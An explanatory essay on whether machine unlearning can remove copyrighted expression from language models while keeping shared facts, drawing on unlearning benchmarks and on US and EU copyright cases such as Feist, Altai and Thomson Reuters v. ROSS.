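# Separating protected expression from shared facts when removing copyrighted material from language models

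## What would it mean to remove a work from a language model but keep its facts?

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Its developers train it on an enormous body of writing, much of it under copyright. The trained model can sometimes reproduce passages of a work nearly word for word, but far more often it can answer questions about the work's content in different words. Copyright covers the reproduced passages but mostly not the answers, because it protects an author's expression and not the facts expressed. "Machine unlearning" techniques change a trained model so that it behaves as if certain texts had not been in its training data. Many people have proposed using these techniques to remove copyrighted works from models, but researchers designed them to erase everything a text contributed, including facts.

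Rightsholders want such removal because a model that can print their work may compete with it, and developers want it because retraining the model from scratch without the work is so expensive. Removal also matters to courts, which can order infringing copies destroyed, as they have with bootleg DVDs. In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) point out that a model could itself be an infringing copy.

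### Tokens, weights and training

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. A separate procedure picks one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the sequence, and runs the model again on the longer sequence. Repeating this a few hundred times produces a page of prose. In *The Files Are in the Computer*, Cooper and Grimmelmann (2025) give the example of a model whose training data include fairy tales, which will probably rate "time" as the most likely token after "once upon a".

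The calculation runs through a neural network, which consists of layers of simple, connected units. Each connection has a strength, stored as a number, and these numbers are the model's weights (or parameters). Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, has about 70 billion of them. The weights hold everything the model keeps from its training. The model has no separate store of documents or facts, and no record of what each text contributed.

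Training sets the weights, which start out random. The training program takes a stretch of text, computes the model's probability for each next token, and scores those probabilities with a number called the loss. The loss for one token is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. The loss is close to 0 when *p* is close to 1, and about 6.9 when *p* is one in a thousand. The program then shifts the weights slightly in the direction that would have reduced the loss, and moves on to the next stretch. After trillions of tokens, the probabilities are good enough for the model to write text.

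Now suppose that one of those stretches is a newspaper report of an earthquake. Training makes the same kind of adjustment for every token in it, without separating wording from fact. Thousands of other texts reinforce some of these adjustments, such as those reflecting that Tokyo is in Japan or that "struck" often follows "earthquake". If other outlets covered the event, their reports also reinforce its place and date. Other adjustments reflect this report's particular word choice and the order in which it presents things. These usually leave little trace after a single pass. But if the training data contains many syndicated and scraped copies of the report, they accumulate until each token is overwhelmingly likely to follow the tokens before it, and the model can recite the report. Repetition is only part of the explanation, and Cooper and colleagues say that nobody fully understands why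 certain texts end up in the weights in this form.

### Reciting a text and knowing what it said

Cooper and Grimmelmann say a model has memorised a piece of training text when someone could reconstruct from the model an exact or near-exact copy of a substantial portion of it. They call it "extraction" when a user deliberately gets the model to output such a copy, and "regurgitation" when the model outputs one, whatever the user intended. Memorisation arises during training and is a property of the weights, whereas extraction happens when someone uses the model. A failed attempt at extraction therefore does not prove that the text is gone, because a different prompt or a direct examination of the weights might still reveal it.

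Their main example comes from the *New York Times*'s December 2023 lawsuit against Microsoft and OpenAI. When prompted with text from a *Times* investigation of New York City's taxi industry, OpenAI's GPT-4 continued with a long stretch of the article. It replaced "Signature yellow cabs" with "yellow cabs" and "priorities" with "key initiatives", and left out a short paragraph about the $855 million the city had made from taxi medallions. Otherwise the two texts were almost identical.

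That passage also contains facts, including that more than 950 drivers had filed for bankruptcy. A model might answer a question with that figure in a sentence that shares no phrase with the *Times*, which would show factual knowledge without extraction. *FictionalQA* (Kirchenbauer, Mongkolsupawan and colleagues, 2025) makes the same distinction. It defines verbatim memorisation as completing a training passage word for word when prompted with its beginning, and "factual memorisation" as being able to answer questions about facts the model has met only inside documents. "Factual knowledge" is a safer name for the second, because it avoids using "memorisation" for two things that copyright treats differently.

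Real facts are difficult to experiment on because it is very hard to tell how often a given fact occurs in a model's training data. Kirchenbauer and colleagues therefore had GPT-4o invent events, with made-up people and places, and describe each one in several formats, such as news articles, blog posts and encyclopedia entries. They then trained several open models further on a mixture of 5% fiction and 95% ordinary web text. With enough repetition, the models could complete the last 50 tokens of the invented documents exactly, but they almost never did so for documents held out of training. Well before that, the models had become better at multiple-choice questions about the invented events, although they had never trained on the questions. Larger models improved more. The models thus learned both the wording and at least some of the content from the same texts.

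Verbatim memorisation and factual learning occurred under different conditions, though. Models trained on bare, structured outlines of the events fitted those outlines almost perfectly but improved least on the questions, while models trained on varied documents in several styles improved most. When the researchers raised the share of fiction to half or all of the mixture, the models memorised text verbatim but showed no sign of wider learning. However, the set of outlines was much smaller, so the training program cycled through it faster, and that alone could explain part of the gap. Scores also rose almost as much on questions about events held out of training, so some of the gain must have come from the general manner of the invented material and not from individual facts.

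Even if wording and facts have different causes, there is only limited evidence that a model stores them in separate places, where an engineer could remove one and leave the other. *The Future of Facts* (2026) summarises research that locates factual associations in the MLP layers, one type of layer in the network. A memorised paragraph has no comparable location. *Guess or Recall?* (2025), drawing on earlier experiments, describes it as spread over many triggers. Certain tokens in the prompt call up certain influential tokens in the continuation, and the model's ordinary fluency fills in the rest. Trying to remove the paragraph therefore means changing parts of the model that also produce all its other text. Facts are not stored as neat records either, since training a model on "A is B" does not teach it that "B is A".

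### Unlearning and the retrained model

Interest in unlearning grew out of concerns about privacy. Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, trace it to about 2016 and the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, which gives people a right to have their personal data erased. If a company has trained a model on the records of many thousands of people and one of them objects, destroying the model seems disproportionate, and training a new one for every objection would be ruinously expensive. Researchers therefore looked for a way to remove one person's influence on the model and leave everyone else's intact.

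The forget set is the data that somebody wants removed. The retain set is the data whose content the model should keep, normally all the rest. Unlearning is judged against the retrained model, which is what the developers would have got by training from the start on the retain set alone. *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026) expresses this in symbols. Let *D* be all the training data, *D*<sub>f</sub> the forget set and *D*<sub>r</sub> the remainder, and let *A* be the training procedure. The original model is *A*(*D*) and the retrained model is *A*(*D*<sub>r</sub>). An unlearning method starts from *A*(*D*) and aims to produce something equivalent to *A*(*D*<sub>r</sub>) with much less computation than retraining.

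"Equivalent" needs a precise definition because training involves chance. For example, the order of the texts varies, and two runs on identical data end with different weights. Exact unlearning therefore requires that the weights an unlearning method produces follow the same probability distribution as the weights from retraining. Agreement on a finite list of prompts is not enough. Hardly anyone can show that a method meets this requirement for a large language model. Bogen and colleagues note that nearly all the methods with even an approximate mathematical guarantee come from older kinds of machine learning, such as classifiers, and do not carry over directly. Language model researchers mostly compare behaviour on tests instead, sometimes using a retrained model as the reference in a small experiment.

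The retraining standard is attractive because it doesn't require anyone to define a text's "influence". If a model is retrained without the text, nothing the new model can do depends on that text. But retraining is expensive, often prohibitively so for today's models according to Bogen and colleagues, and it has to be repeated for each new request.

### Removing and suppressing

The term "unlearning" covers two aims, removal and suppression. Removal takes the information out of the weights, while suppression only keeps it out of the outputs. An output filter, which checks text as the model generates it and blocks anything too close to a protected work, achieves only suppression. Training a model to decline certain requests is also suppression; as Xu and colleagues put it, refusal alone does not establish removal.

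Methods that alter the weights are harder to classify. *SoK* (2025), a survey of the field, sorts them by intention into those that aim to remove the knowledge itself and those that steer the model's behaviour and leave internal traces. Bogen and colleagues are stricter and class most methods for generative models as suppression, even those that change the weights, because the methods only make the unwanted text less likely and cannot rule it out. The stricter reading seems the better default, because a change in the weights does not show that the text is gone, which has to be tested by trying to recover it.

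A good filter may resolve a copyright complaint that a chatbot prints pages of a novel, but not a complaint that the weights contain a copy of the novel, because the filter leaves the weights unchanged. A filter is also part of the service around the model, so people who download openly released weights do not get it.

Removing a work may not prevent a model from producing something very like it, since models can closely reproduce texts or images they never trained on. Bogen and colleagues give the example of CommonCanvas, an image generator trained only on pictures with Creative Commons licences. Its training set contained no unlicensed copies of Disney's drawings, but it did include people's own photographs, some of which showed Mickey Mouse. The model can generate a recognisable Mickey Mouse.

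### One earthquake in two wordings

In an example from *DUSK*, a benchmark for unlearning (Jeung, Yoon and colleagues, 2026), the *New York Times* asks for the deletion of an article that contains the sentence "A 6.2 magnitude earthquake struck Tokyo on Monday." Wikipedia, which stays in the training data, has "A strong tremor shook the Japanese capital at the start of the week." A method that erases everything the *Times* article taught will damage the model's ability to say where the earthquake happened. The field's standard is a model retrained without the article, which would still learn the location from Wikipedia. By that standard, a method should remove the *Times*'s phrasing but keep the facts that both sources share. Researchers have not always tested for this. Jeung, Yoon and colleagues (2025) observed in the first version of the paper that MUSE, an earlier benchmark that addresses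 copyright, expects a method to erase both a document's text and the knowledge in it.

So far the retrained model and copyright lead to the same result, but they differ on the magnitude in the example. The Wikipedia sentence gives the city and roughly the day, but it has "strong" where the *Times* has "6.2". The 2025 version counts the magnitude among the facts that the two sentences share, though strictly they do not share it. If no other retained text gives the figure, a retrained model will lack it, and an unlearning method that meets the standard has to delete it, even though copyright gives the *Times* no claim over the number. The same is true of the 950 bankrupt taxi drivers. *Times* reporters counted the court filings, but the count is still a fact, and the retrained model loses it if no retained text repeats it.

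Unlearning is meant to remove a document's whole influence, but copyright protects only part of the document. Jeung and colleagues call the knowledge in the forget set *K*<sub>f</sub> and the knowledge in the retain set *K*<sub>r</sub>. Under the unlearning standard, the model keeps what is in both and loses what is only in *K*<sub>f</sub>. Copyright doesn't protect plain facts in either case, so the standard removes more than copyright requires when it drops facts found only in *K*<sub>f</sub>.

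Retraining without the work can also remove too little. Reviewers quote well-known books, and other sites copy popular articles. Those passages stay in the training data when the original is deleted, and the retrained model may memorise them from there. Such a model meets the standard by definition but can still output protected text. Bogen and colleagues point out more generally that duplicates and related works in the remaining data can bring back what a deletion was supposed to remove.

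Texts marked for forgetting often share facts with texts marked for keeping, at least in the data that researchers use. *From Chaos to Clarity* (Jiang, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) used software to extract facts from the MUSE collections as triples, each made of two entities and their relation. It found 24,763 facts in the news articles marked for forgetting, and 31.7% of these also appeared in the articles marked for keeping. For the books, the share was 33.7% of 41,123 facts. These figures are rough because only identical triples count as matches. This misses shared facts that the software recorded under different relations, and identical triples can mean different things in context. The figure for books is also harder to interpret because the extracted facts include fictional ones, such as that Harry Potter attends Hogwarts School, and a detail that a novelist made up may not be free to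 reuse in the way that the date of an earthquake is. The news figure does not have that problem, and it implies that a model retrained only on the articles marked for keeping could still have learned about a third of the facts extracted from the others.

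## Which parts of a text does copyright protect?

In the United States, section 102(b) of the Copyright Act (17 U.S.C. 102(b)) excludes from protection any "idea, procedure, process, system, method of operation, concept, principle, or discovery" in a work, however the author describes or illustrates it. Although the list does not name facts, the Supreme Court reads it as covering them, since people discover facts and do not create them. Anyone may therefore repeat an earthquake's magnitude, but copyright still protects the author's own wording, arrangement and developed detail.

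Congress enacted that sentence in 1976, but the rule goes back to *Baker v. Selden*, from the Supreme Court's 1879 term. Selden's 1859 book explained a system of bookkeeping and included blank forms for using it. Baker later sold account books that achieved much the same result with different columns and headings, and Selden's widow sued. Justice Bradley held that the copyright covered Selden's explanation of the system but not the system itself. Someone who wants to own a useful method must apply for a patent, and an examiner then checks that the method is new. Protecting methods by copyright would have given authors monopolies without that check.

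Bradley added that if people could not use the system without forms like Selden's, they were free to use the forms too. Judges later developed the merger doctrine from that remark.

### Facts and the work of finding them

The leading case on facts is *Feist Publications v. Rural Telephone Service* (1991). Rural, a telephone company in Kansas, published a directory with about 7,700 white-pages listings. Feist, which made directories for larger areas, asked for a licence to use the listings and used them without one when Rural refused. In Feist's directory, 1,309 entries matched Rural's exactly, including four fictitious subscribers whom Rural had planted to catch copiers. Feist won the case even though it had undoubtedly copied the listings.

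Justice Sandra Day O'Connor reasoned that the Constitution allows copyright only in original works. A work is original if its author created it independently and with at least a minimal degree of creativity. A telephone company does not create a subscriber's name and town by writing them down. O'Connor also rejected the "sweat of the brow" theory, under which some lower courts had protected directories as a reward for the labour of compiling them. However hard a fact was to find, copyright does not protect it, so anyone may repeat the *New York Times*'s count of bankrupt taxi drivers.

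A compiler of facts can still earn a copyright by choosing and arranging them with some creativity. The standard is low, but Rural's alphabetical list of all its subscribers did not meet it. If Rural had picked the county's forty best restaurants and grouped them by the occasions they suited, it would have had a copyright in the choice and the grouping, but anyone could still have copied the addresses. O'Connor noted that later writers may take facts out of the setting an author gave them and restate or reshuffle them. A language model should still be able to do much the same with an article's facts after the article is removed from it.

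In *Corbello v. Valli* (2020), a dispute over an autobiography and the musical *Jersey Boys*, the federal appeals court for the western states (the Ninth Circuit) held that a copyright owner who presents a book as true cannot later claim that parts of it are fiction in order to sue. Unlearning researchers therefore do not need to verify each claim in a newspaper before classifying it as a fact. This reasoning does not apply to the invented details of a novel, because the novelist never presented them as true.

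### Thin and thick protection

How similar a copy must be before it infringes depends on how much freedom the original author had. Judge Alex Kozinski of the Ninth Circuit gave two examples in a 2010 dispute over the design of Bratz dolls. A director could make a film about an alien attack in countless ways, so the film has thick (or broad) protection, and another film can infringe by being substantially similar to it. There are few ways to paint a red bouncy ball on a blank canvas, so the painting has thin protection, and only a virtually identical painting would infringe. In *Feist*, O'Connor described the copyright in a factual compilation as thin.

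Copyright protects news more than a directory but less than a novel. Reporters don't invent the events, but they choose which details to include, where to begin and how to phrase the story. A four-line report of an earthquake leaves little room for such choices, so its publisher would probably need to show nearly word-for-word copying to prove infringement. A long investigation with scenes and a distinctive voice gets more protection. Any fixed threshold for copied words will therefore be too strict for some texts and too lenient for others.

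Copyright also doesn't protect stock elements, which a subject or genre more or less requires. Lawyers call them *scènes à faire*, roughly "scenes that must be done". In *Hoehling v. Universal City Studios* (1980), the writer of a book about the Hindenburg disaster sued over a film that shared his theory that a crew member had sabotaged the airship. The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York, held that anyone could use a theory offered as history. It also disregarded the beer-hall scene and the "Heil Hitler" greetings, since almost any film set in 1930s Germany might contain them. News articles have stock phrases too, such as "police are appealing for witnesses". Anyone may use these, even if they copied them directly from someone else's article.

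### Filtration, step by step

If a court compared two whole texts, the facts and stock phrases they share would count towards infringement. The Second Circuit set out a procedure for avoiding this in *Computer Associates v. Altai* (1992). A programmer who had moved from Computer Associates to Altai wrote a program called OSCAR for Altai, copying about 30% of it from his former employer's code. When Altai's managers found out, they had eight other programmers rewrite the copied parts without him. Altai accepted that the old version infringed and did not appeal that finding, so the remaining dispute was over the rewritten version, which did the same job in new code.

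The procedure has three steps. In abstraction, the court describes the program at several levels of generality, from individual lines of code up to its overall purpose. Judge Learned Hand had described plays in the same way in 1930 and warned that protection stops somewhere among the levels, at a boundary that "nobody has ever been able to fix". In filtration, the court removes from each level whatever copyright does not cover: ideas, elements dictated by efficiency or outside circumstances, and material from the public domain. In comparison, the court asks whether the defendant copied any of what is left, and how much the copied part matters to the plaintiff's work as a whole. Very little in the rewritten OSCAR matched what was left of the Computer Associates program, and Altai won.

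Altai's programmers removed protected expression from a working system and kept what the system could do. They could do this because they knew which lines their colleague had copied, but nobody knows which weights in a language model hold copied expression.

The Second Circuit designed its procedure for software, and applying it to prose takes more judgement. Here is an invented news paragraph to try it on:

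> The Corrin footbridge fell into the river at 4:10 on Tuesday morning, and nobody heard it go. By breakfast 312 households on the east bank had no power. "We've been asking them to close it since March," said Ruth Ossery, who chairs the residents' association. The council said that an investigation was under way. For 61 years the bridge had taken children to school. On Tuesday its handrail lay across the cricket pitch like a dropped comb.

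At the most general level, this is a story about an old bridge that collapses after residents warned about it, which is an idea anyone may use. The next level down is a list of the events. The more specific levels below that include the reporter's selection and ordering of those events and the reporter's wording.

| Element | What it is | Result of filtration |
|---|---|---|
| The collapse and its time, the 312 households, the 61 years | Fact | Set aside |
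| Ossery's remark | Quotation from a third party | Set aside, because the reporter did not compose it |
| "an investigation was under way" | Stock phrase | Set aside |
| "nobody heard it go" | Fact, with a little original phrasing | Doubtful |
| "like a dropped comb" | Original phrasing | Kept |
| Leaving the official statement behind to end on the school run and the handrail | Arrangement | Kept, with thin protection |

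Ossery's words are not the newspaper's expression, though they may be someone else's. In *Harper & Row v. Nation Enterprises* (1985), a case about President Ford's memoirs, the Supreme Court said that a later writer may copy the parts of a work that did not originate with its author, including facts and borrowed quotations. But the reporter's decision to use that remark, out of everything Ossery said, does count towards the selection.

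Two judges could easily disagree about "nobody heard it go". The comb is the reporter's own, but the US Copyright Office does not register short phrases, so a claim over those four words alone would probably fail. They are useful to the newspaper because they strengthen a claim over the whole article. Courts also have to filter units larger than a single word. Every word in the paragraph is in the dictionary, so a court that filtered word by word would find nothing to protect in any text.

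Suppose a rival outlet writes, "A footbridge at Corrin collapsed early on Tuesday and 312 homes lost power. Residents had asked the council since March to close it." The rival has relied heavily on the reporter's work but has taken nothing that copyright protects. If it also repeats the last two sentences of the original, it has taken the part where the reporter had the most freedom. Rewording the whole article while keeping its selection and order of material would raise the harder question of non-literal copying.

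### When a fact has only a few wordings

One sentence of the paragraph is hard to place in the table. "By breakfast 312 households on the east bank had no power" states a fact, but the reporter also chose the words. There are only a few plain ways to state that fact, so if the newspaper owned this wording and its close variants, it would in practice own the fact. The merger doctrine prevents this. When an idea or fact can be expressed in only one or a few ways, the idea and its expression are said to merge, and others may use the expression too.

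The classic example is *Morrissey v. Procter & Gamble* (1967), decided by the First Circuit, a federal appeals court. Frank Morrissey had a copyright in the rules of a sweepstakes that used entrants' social security numbers. Procter & Gamble ran a similar promotion, and its first rule, which told entrants to print their name, address and number on a boxtop or plain paper, was almost identical to Morrissey's. The judges accepted that there was evidence of copying and that the rule could have been worded in other ways. They still ruled for Procter & Gamble, because a rule this simple can be worded in only a limited number of ways, and a few people could copyright them all and prevent anyone else from running the contest.

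*Kregos v. Associated Press* (1991) shows that merger can depend on how a court defines the idea. George Kregos sold newspapers a form that summarised each starting baseball pitcher in nine statistics, and the Associated Press published a nearly identical one. If the idea is "a form that helps readers compare pitchers", many different selections of statistics can express it, so there is no merger. If the idea is "these nine statistics are the ones that best predict the game", only one selection can express it, so the idea and expression merge. Judge Jon Newman of the Second Circuit chose the broader definition because Kregos's selection reflected taste and opinion. He thought that idea and expression would merge in a doctor's list of the symptoms that identify a disease, because copyright in the list would come close to ownership of the diagnosis.

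Courts also disagree about the effect of merger. In *Morrissey*, the First Circuit treated it as a reason to deny copyright in the rule altogether. Newman preferred to consider it when deciding whether the defendant had infringed, because a court can judge the range of alternatives more realistically with the alleged copy in front of it. The Ninth Circuit likewise treats merger as a defence. The choice affects who has to prove what, and also how to mark up a text for removal. If merger denies copyright, an annotator can mark the sentence about the 312 households as unprotected for every purpose. But if merger is only a defence, the sentence keeps its copyright, and whether copying it infringes depends on what the particular copier did with it.

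### Thomson Reuters v. ROSS

These doctrines came up in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc*, an AI training case about very short texts. Westlaw, Thomson Reuters' legal research service, provides judicial opinions, which nobody owns, and adds headnotes, which briefly state each opinion's points of law and link to the relevant passages. Judge Montgomery-Reeves (2026) explains that the company's editors aim to keep each headnote within 800 characters and generally follow the court's own language, but a headnote must also make sense to someone who has not read the opinion.

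ROSS Intelligence wanted to build a search engine that took legal questions in plain language. The tool picked relevant passages from about ten million judicial opinions and did not generate text. To train it, ROSS needed examples of questions matched with good and bad answers. It asked to license Westlaw's content, but Westlaw's owner, Thomson Reuters, refused because ROSS was a competitor. ROSS then bought about 25,000 training memos from LegalEase Solutions. Each memo had a legal question and four to six passages from opinions, which the drafters had labelled great, good, topical or irrelevant. The drafters used thousands of Westlaw headnotes to frame the questions. The "great" passage was most often the one that Westlaw had linked to the headnote.

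Thomson Reuters sued in 2020. ROSS shut down its platform the next year and blamed the cost of the litigation, according to Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Upholds Thomson Reuters' Landmark Win in AI Training Lawsuit* (2026).

The trial judge, Stephanos Bibas, changed his mind about what makes a headnote original. In 2023 he thought it depended on how far the headnote's text overlapped with the opinion's, and he left the issue to a jury. In his revised ruling, Bibas (2025), in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc*, compared the editor to a sculptor, who creates a protected work by choosing what to cut away from a block of marble that has no copyright. On this view, even a headnote that quotes the court word for word is original, because the editor chose those words from a long opinion.

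ROSS objected on appeal that an uncopyrighted sentence in an opinion cannot acquire a copyright when somebody isolates it, according to the legal news service Law360. The objection is strong, because a sculptor's cutting produces a shape that was not visible before, whereas an editor who lifts a sentence leaves it unchanged. Selecting many such sentences can make a compilation original under *Feist*, but that copyright covers the selection and would not stop anybody from repeating one sentence.

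The ruling against ROSS did not depend on verbatim headnotes, though. Bibas compared each of the 2,830 headnotes that ROSS's own expert had singled out with the corresponding memo question and opinion. He ruled for Thomson Reuters only where the question closely tracked the headnote and the headnote did not closely track the opinion. That left 2,243 headnotes, about a tenth of the 21,787 that Thomson Reuters had accused ROSS of copying. The rest were left for trial. This amounts to filtration by comparison with a known source. Wording that the headnote shares with the opinion cannot be the editor's, so the court looks for resemblance between the question and the headnote in the wording that differs from the opinion.

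ROSS also argued that protection for headnotes is thin, so only virtually identical questions could infringe. Bibas declined to adopt the Ninth Circuit's test by name but accepted its underlying principle that the less protectable expression a work has, the closer a copy must be to infringe. He treated thin and thick protection as ends of a spectrum.

The actual headnotes are under seal, so the judge made up an example from *Feist*. The opinion defines an original work as one that its author "independently created" and that has "at least some minimal degree of creativity". The invented headnote keeps both phrases but drops an aside and changes the opening, and the invented memo question turns the headnote into a question. The example is awkward because nearly everything of substance in the headnote is the Supreme Court's, and the editor only compressed it. If all 2,243 headnotes were like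 this one, ROSS's case would look much better than it did to the judge. By his own criterion, the actual headnotes should differ more from the opinions than this one does.

Bibas treated merger as a defence and rejected it in three short sentences because there are many ways to express a point of law from an opinion. He rejected the stock-elements defence just as briefly because nothing about an opinion requires anyone to condense it into Westlaw's headnotes.

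### The appeal and the argument over merger

On 29 September 2026 the Third Circuit, the federal appeals court for Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Delaware, affirmed the ruling in the first decision by a US appeals court on copyright and AI training. The judges had mostly avoided originality at the argument in June, according to MLex's *US Third Circuit zeroes in on fair use not copyrightability*, but their opinion decided it. Writing for the panel, Montgomery-Reeves called the dispute an ordinary copyright case and held that the headnotes had the necessary creative spark. According to the commentator Brinsa's account of the opinion in *Fair Use Looks Past the Model* (2026), editors had to decide which points of law mattered and how to word them. The panel did not endorse the sculptor's argument in full. It left open whether a headnote that copies the court verbatim could be protected by copyright,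 because none of the 2,243 headnotes did.

The panel also rejected fair use, the defence that permits some unlicensed copying after a court weighs four factors, including the purpose of the use and its effect on the market. ROSS's users never saw a headnote, and Bibas had counted that in ROSS's favour when he weighed the amount taken. The appeals judges disagreed, as Brinsa reports, partly because each headnote is a complete work. They also thought it decisive that ROSS could have written its questions from the free opinions but used headnotes because that was quicker: "Unlike necessity, ease is not a justification for copying." The infringing copies were thus training documents, which ROSS could not have removed by changing its outputs.

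The trial judge had certified two questions for appeal, originality and fair use, but not merger. ROSS's supporters still urged the panel to hold that merger keeps individual headnotes out of copyright altogether, and the panel affirmed without accepting this argument. Within days, Authors Alliance, a non-profit that promotes wide access to authors' work, published *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026), in which Dave Hansen wrote that the court "gets merger wrong".

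*Morrissey* partly supports that criticism. The First Circuit found merger in that case even though the sweepstakes rule could have been worded differently. A headnote editor has not many more options than the writer of that rule had, because a headnote must state one point of law accurately and briefly, in terms close to the court's. A competitor trying to state the same point correctly will often write something similar.

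The facts of the 2,243 headnotes, however, weigh against merger. Each headnote differs noticeably from the passage it summarises, so at least two wordings of the point already existed. The memo writers could have based their questions on the court's wording, but they followed the editor's. On balance, rejecting merger seems defensible for such headnotes, and much less so for one like the invented example. The general claim that points of law can be expressed in many ways doesn't settle either case. As *Kregos* showed, the answer depends on how specifically one defines the point, and a judge would have to define it separately for each headnote.

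Rightsholders have paid more attention to the other half of the decision. In *Fair Use Analysis in 'Thomson Reuters' Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*, written for the Copyright Alliance, which represents rightsholders, Madigan (2026) sees it as a warning to companies being sued over generative AI. The judges stressed that ROSS's tool was not generative, but copyright lawyers expected early tests of the reasoning in those lawsuits, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*. Law360's *Westlaw AI Fight Warrants Full Court Review, 3rd Circ. Told* reports that ROSS has asked the full Third Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the panel "asked the wrong question" at every turn.

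The decision supports removing only one part of a headnote from a model, the editor's wording where it departs from the court's, because that wording is protected expression. Copyright does not protect the rule of law that the headnote states or the court's own sentence. The model can still explain what originality means in copyright, since that knowledge does not belong to Thomson Reuters.

### The European standard

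In the European Union, a work is original if it is the "author's own intellectual creation", meaning that it reflects free and creative choices. Labour alone does not suffice there either. Even very short texts can meet this threshold. In *Infopaq* (2009), a Danish media-monitoring company stored and printed 11-word extracts from newspaper articles, each made up of a search term and the five words on either side. The EU's Court of Justice held that nobody owns single words, but that an author can show creativity in choosing, ordering and combining them. An 11-word extract could therefore be protected if it expressed that creativity, and the Court left national judges to decide whether these extracts did.

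EU law has no separate merger doctrine, but courts reach a similar result when they decide whether a work is original. In *Funke Medien* (2019), Germany relied on copyright to stop a newspaper group from publishing leaked military reports about Afghanistan. The Court of Justice held that a purely informative report has no copyright if its information essentially determines its content, so that the information and the expression are inseparable. Like the First Circuit in *Morrissey*, the court treated this as a question of whether copyright exists at all.

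In Europe, a 1996 directive protects some collections of facts through a right separate from copyright. The maker of a database has this right, normally for 15 years, if obtaining, checking or presenting its contents took substantial investment. The maker can stop others from taking a substantial part of the database, even if the database is not original. Investment in creating the data does not count, so a telephone company that lists its own subscribers might still have no claim.

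## Can copying infringe without repeating the words?

A Japanese translation of an English novel may not share one word with it, but the translator still needs the author's permission. So does a screenwriter who adapts the story with new dialogue. Reusing a work's plot, characters or structure in new words is called non-literal copying. Language models paraphrase text far more often than they repeat it verbatim, so a developer could stop a model from ever repeating a sentence of a novel and still face a claim that the model infringes by retelling the story.

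In the United States, a copyright owner has to prove that the defendant copied the work, directly or indirectly, and that the result is substantially similar to it. A coincidental resemblance doesn't count as copying. Substantial similarity means that the defendant took enough protected expression to infringe. A judge can compare the texts side by side when whole paragraphs match, but when only the story matches, the judge first has to decide how much of the story copyright protects.

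### Plots and characters

The standard answer comes from *Nichols v. Universal Pictures* (1930), where Learned Hand set out his levels of abstraction. Anne Nichols wrote *Abie's Irish Rose*, a Broadway hit about a young Jewish man who marries an Irish Catholic woman and tells his father she is Jewish. Both fathers are furious when they learn the truth, but grandchildren reconcile them. Universal then made *The Cohens and the Kellys*, a film in which a Jewish shopkeeper's daughter secretly marries an Irish policeman's son. The fathers in the film are already feuding, and they make peace after the shopkeeper learns that a fortune he thought he had inherited belongs to the other family.

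Hand accepted that copyright must protect more than the literal text, since otherwise a plagiarist could escape by making trivial changes. But a play can be described at increasing levels of generality, from the script itself to a scene-by-scene account, an outline of the plot, and finally a phrase such as "a comedy about a mixed marriage". The play and the film shared a quarrel between fathers of different religions, a marriage between their children, a grandchild and a reconciliation. Hand thought these shared elements were too general for anyone to own, and Universal won.

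He treated characters the same way. If *Twelfth Night* were in copyright, another playwright could still write about a drunken knight who disturbs the household, but might infringe by imitating Sir Toby Belch closely enough. The less an author develops a character, the less copyright protects it. The fathers in Nichols's play were stock figures, so copyright gave them little protection.

Copyright can protect a well-developed character even in a story its author never told. In 2009 the Swedish writer Fredrik Colting published a novel about an elderly man who was recognisably Holden Caulfield from J.D. Salinger's *The Catcher in the Rye*, though almost all the events in it were new. A federal judge in New York held that copyright covered Holden as a character and barred the book's publication in the United States. The Second Circuit sent the case back because the judge had used the wrong standard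 for injunctions, but it agreed that Salinger would probably win on infringement.

### Ordinary and "more discerning" observers

Under the ordinary observer test, judges and juries decide similarity by considering whether an average person would recognise the second work as taken from the first, overlooking differences that only someone looking for them would notice. But this imagined person might be struck by resemblances that don't count towards infringement. For example, two detective novels could seem very alike only because both have a rainy city, a corrupt mayor and a hero who drinks.

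Courts in New York therefore use a stricter version of the test when a work mixes protected and unprotected elements. The "more discerning" observer filters out the unprotected elements as part of the comparison and compares only the rest. IPWatchdog's *OpenAI Loses Bid to Dismiss Multi-District Class Action Over ChatGPT Outputs* gives characters, plot and setting as examples of protected elements, and lists stock themes, stock characters and abstract ideas as unprotected.

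The same courts also warn against dissecting a work so finely that nothing protected remains, and they let juries consider its "total concept and feel". This is in tension with asking a discerning observer to ignore the unprotected parts, because an overall impression depends on everything in the work.

### Facts about people who never existed

Many statements in a novel look like facts, but in law they are not, because somebody made them up. For example, a reader who writes that Harry Potter attends Eton has made a mistake, since he attends Hogwarts. Copyright leaves the date of an earthquake free to use because it is a fact, but that reasoning, from *Feist*, doesn't apply to Hogwarts.

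The leading case is *Castle Rock Entertainment v. Carol Publishing Group* (1998), about *The Seinfeld Aptitude Test*, a book of 643 trivia questions on the television comedy *Seinfeld*. The first question asked what George pretends to be to impress a woman (a marine biologist). Carol Publishing argued that the book only tested facts about the series. The Second Circuit replied that true facts about *Seinfeld* would include the actors' identities or how long an episode took to shoot. George's pretend job is expression that the scriptwriters invented, and the book infringed even though most of its wording was new.

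The judges also considered how much was copied. They treated the series as one work and counted all the questions together, and the 643 borrowed fragments were clearly more than a trivial taking. A chatbot that answers one question about George takes almost nothing, but *Castle Rock* provides no method for adding up thousands of answers a chatbot gives to different people.

Ten years later, J.K. Rowling and Warner Bros. sued RDR Books over a planned print version of the Harry Potter Lexicon, a fan website. Its author, Steven Vander Ark, explained Rowling's characters, creatures and spells in more than 2,400 alphabetical entries. In *Warner Bros. v. RDR Books* (2008), Judge Robert Patterson followed *Castle Rock* and held that the Lexicon was substantially similar to the novels because it took a large amount of invented detail, often in Rowling's own phrases. The entries broke up and rearranged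 her narrative, but he held that this made no difference.

Patterson still thought that such guides benefit readers and that the law should encourage them. The Lexicon failed as fair use mainly because Vander Ark had copied more of Rowling's language than a reference book needed, especially from two short companion volumes in which she catalogued parts of the invented world herself. A revised version came out the next year. A guide to a fictional world may therefore be lawful, but its publisher needs a defence such as fair use, which the publisher of a guide to a real place like Kansas does not need.

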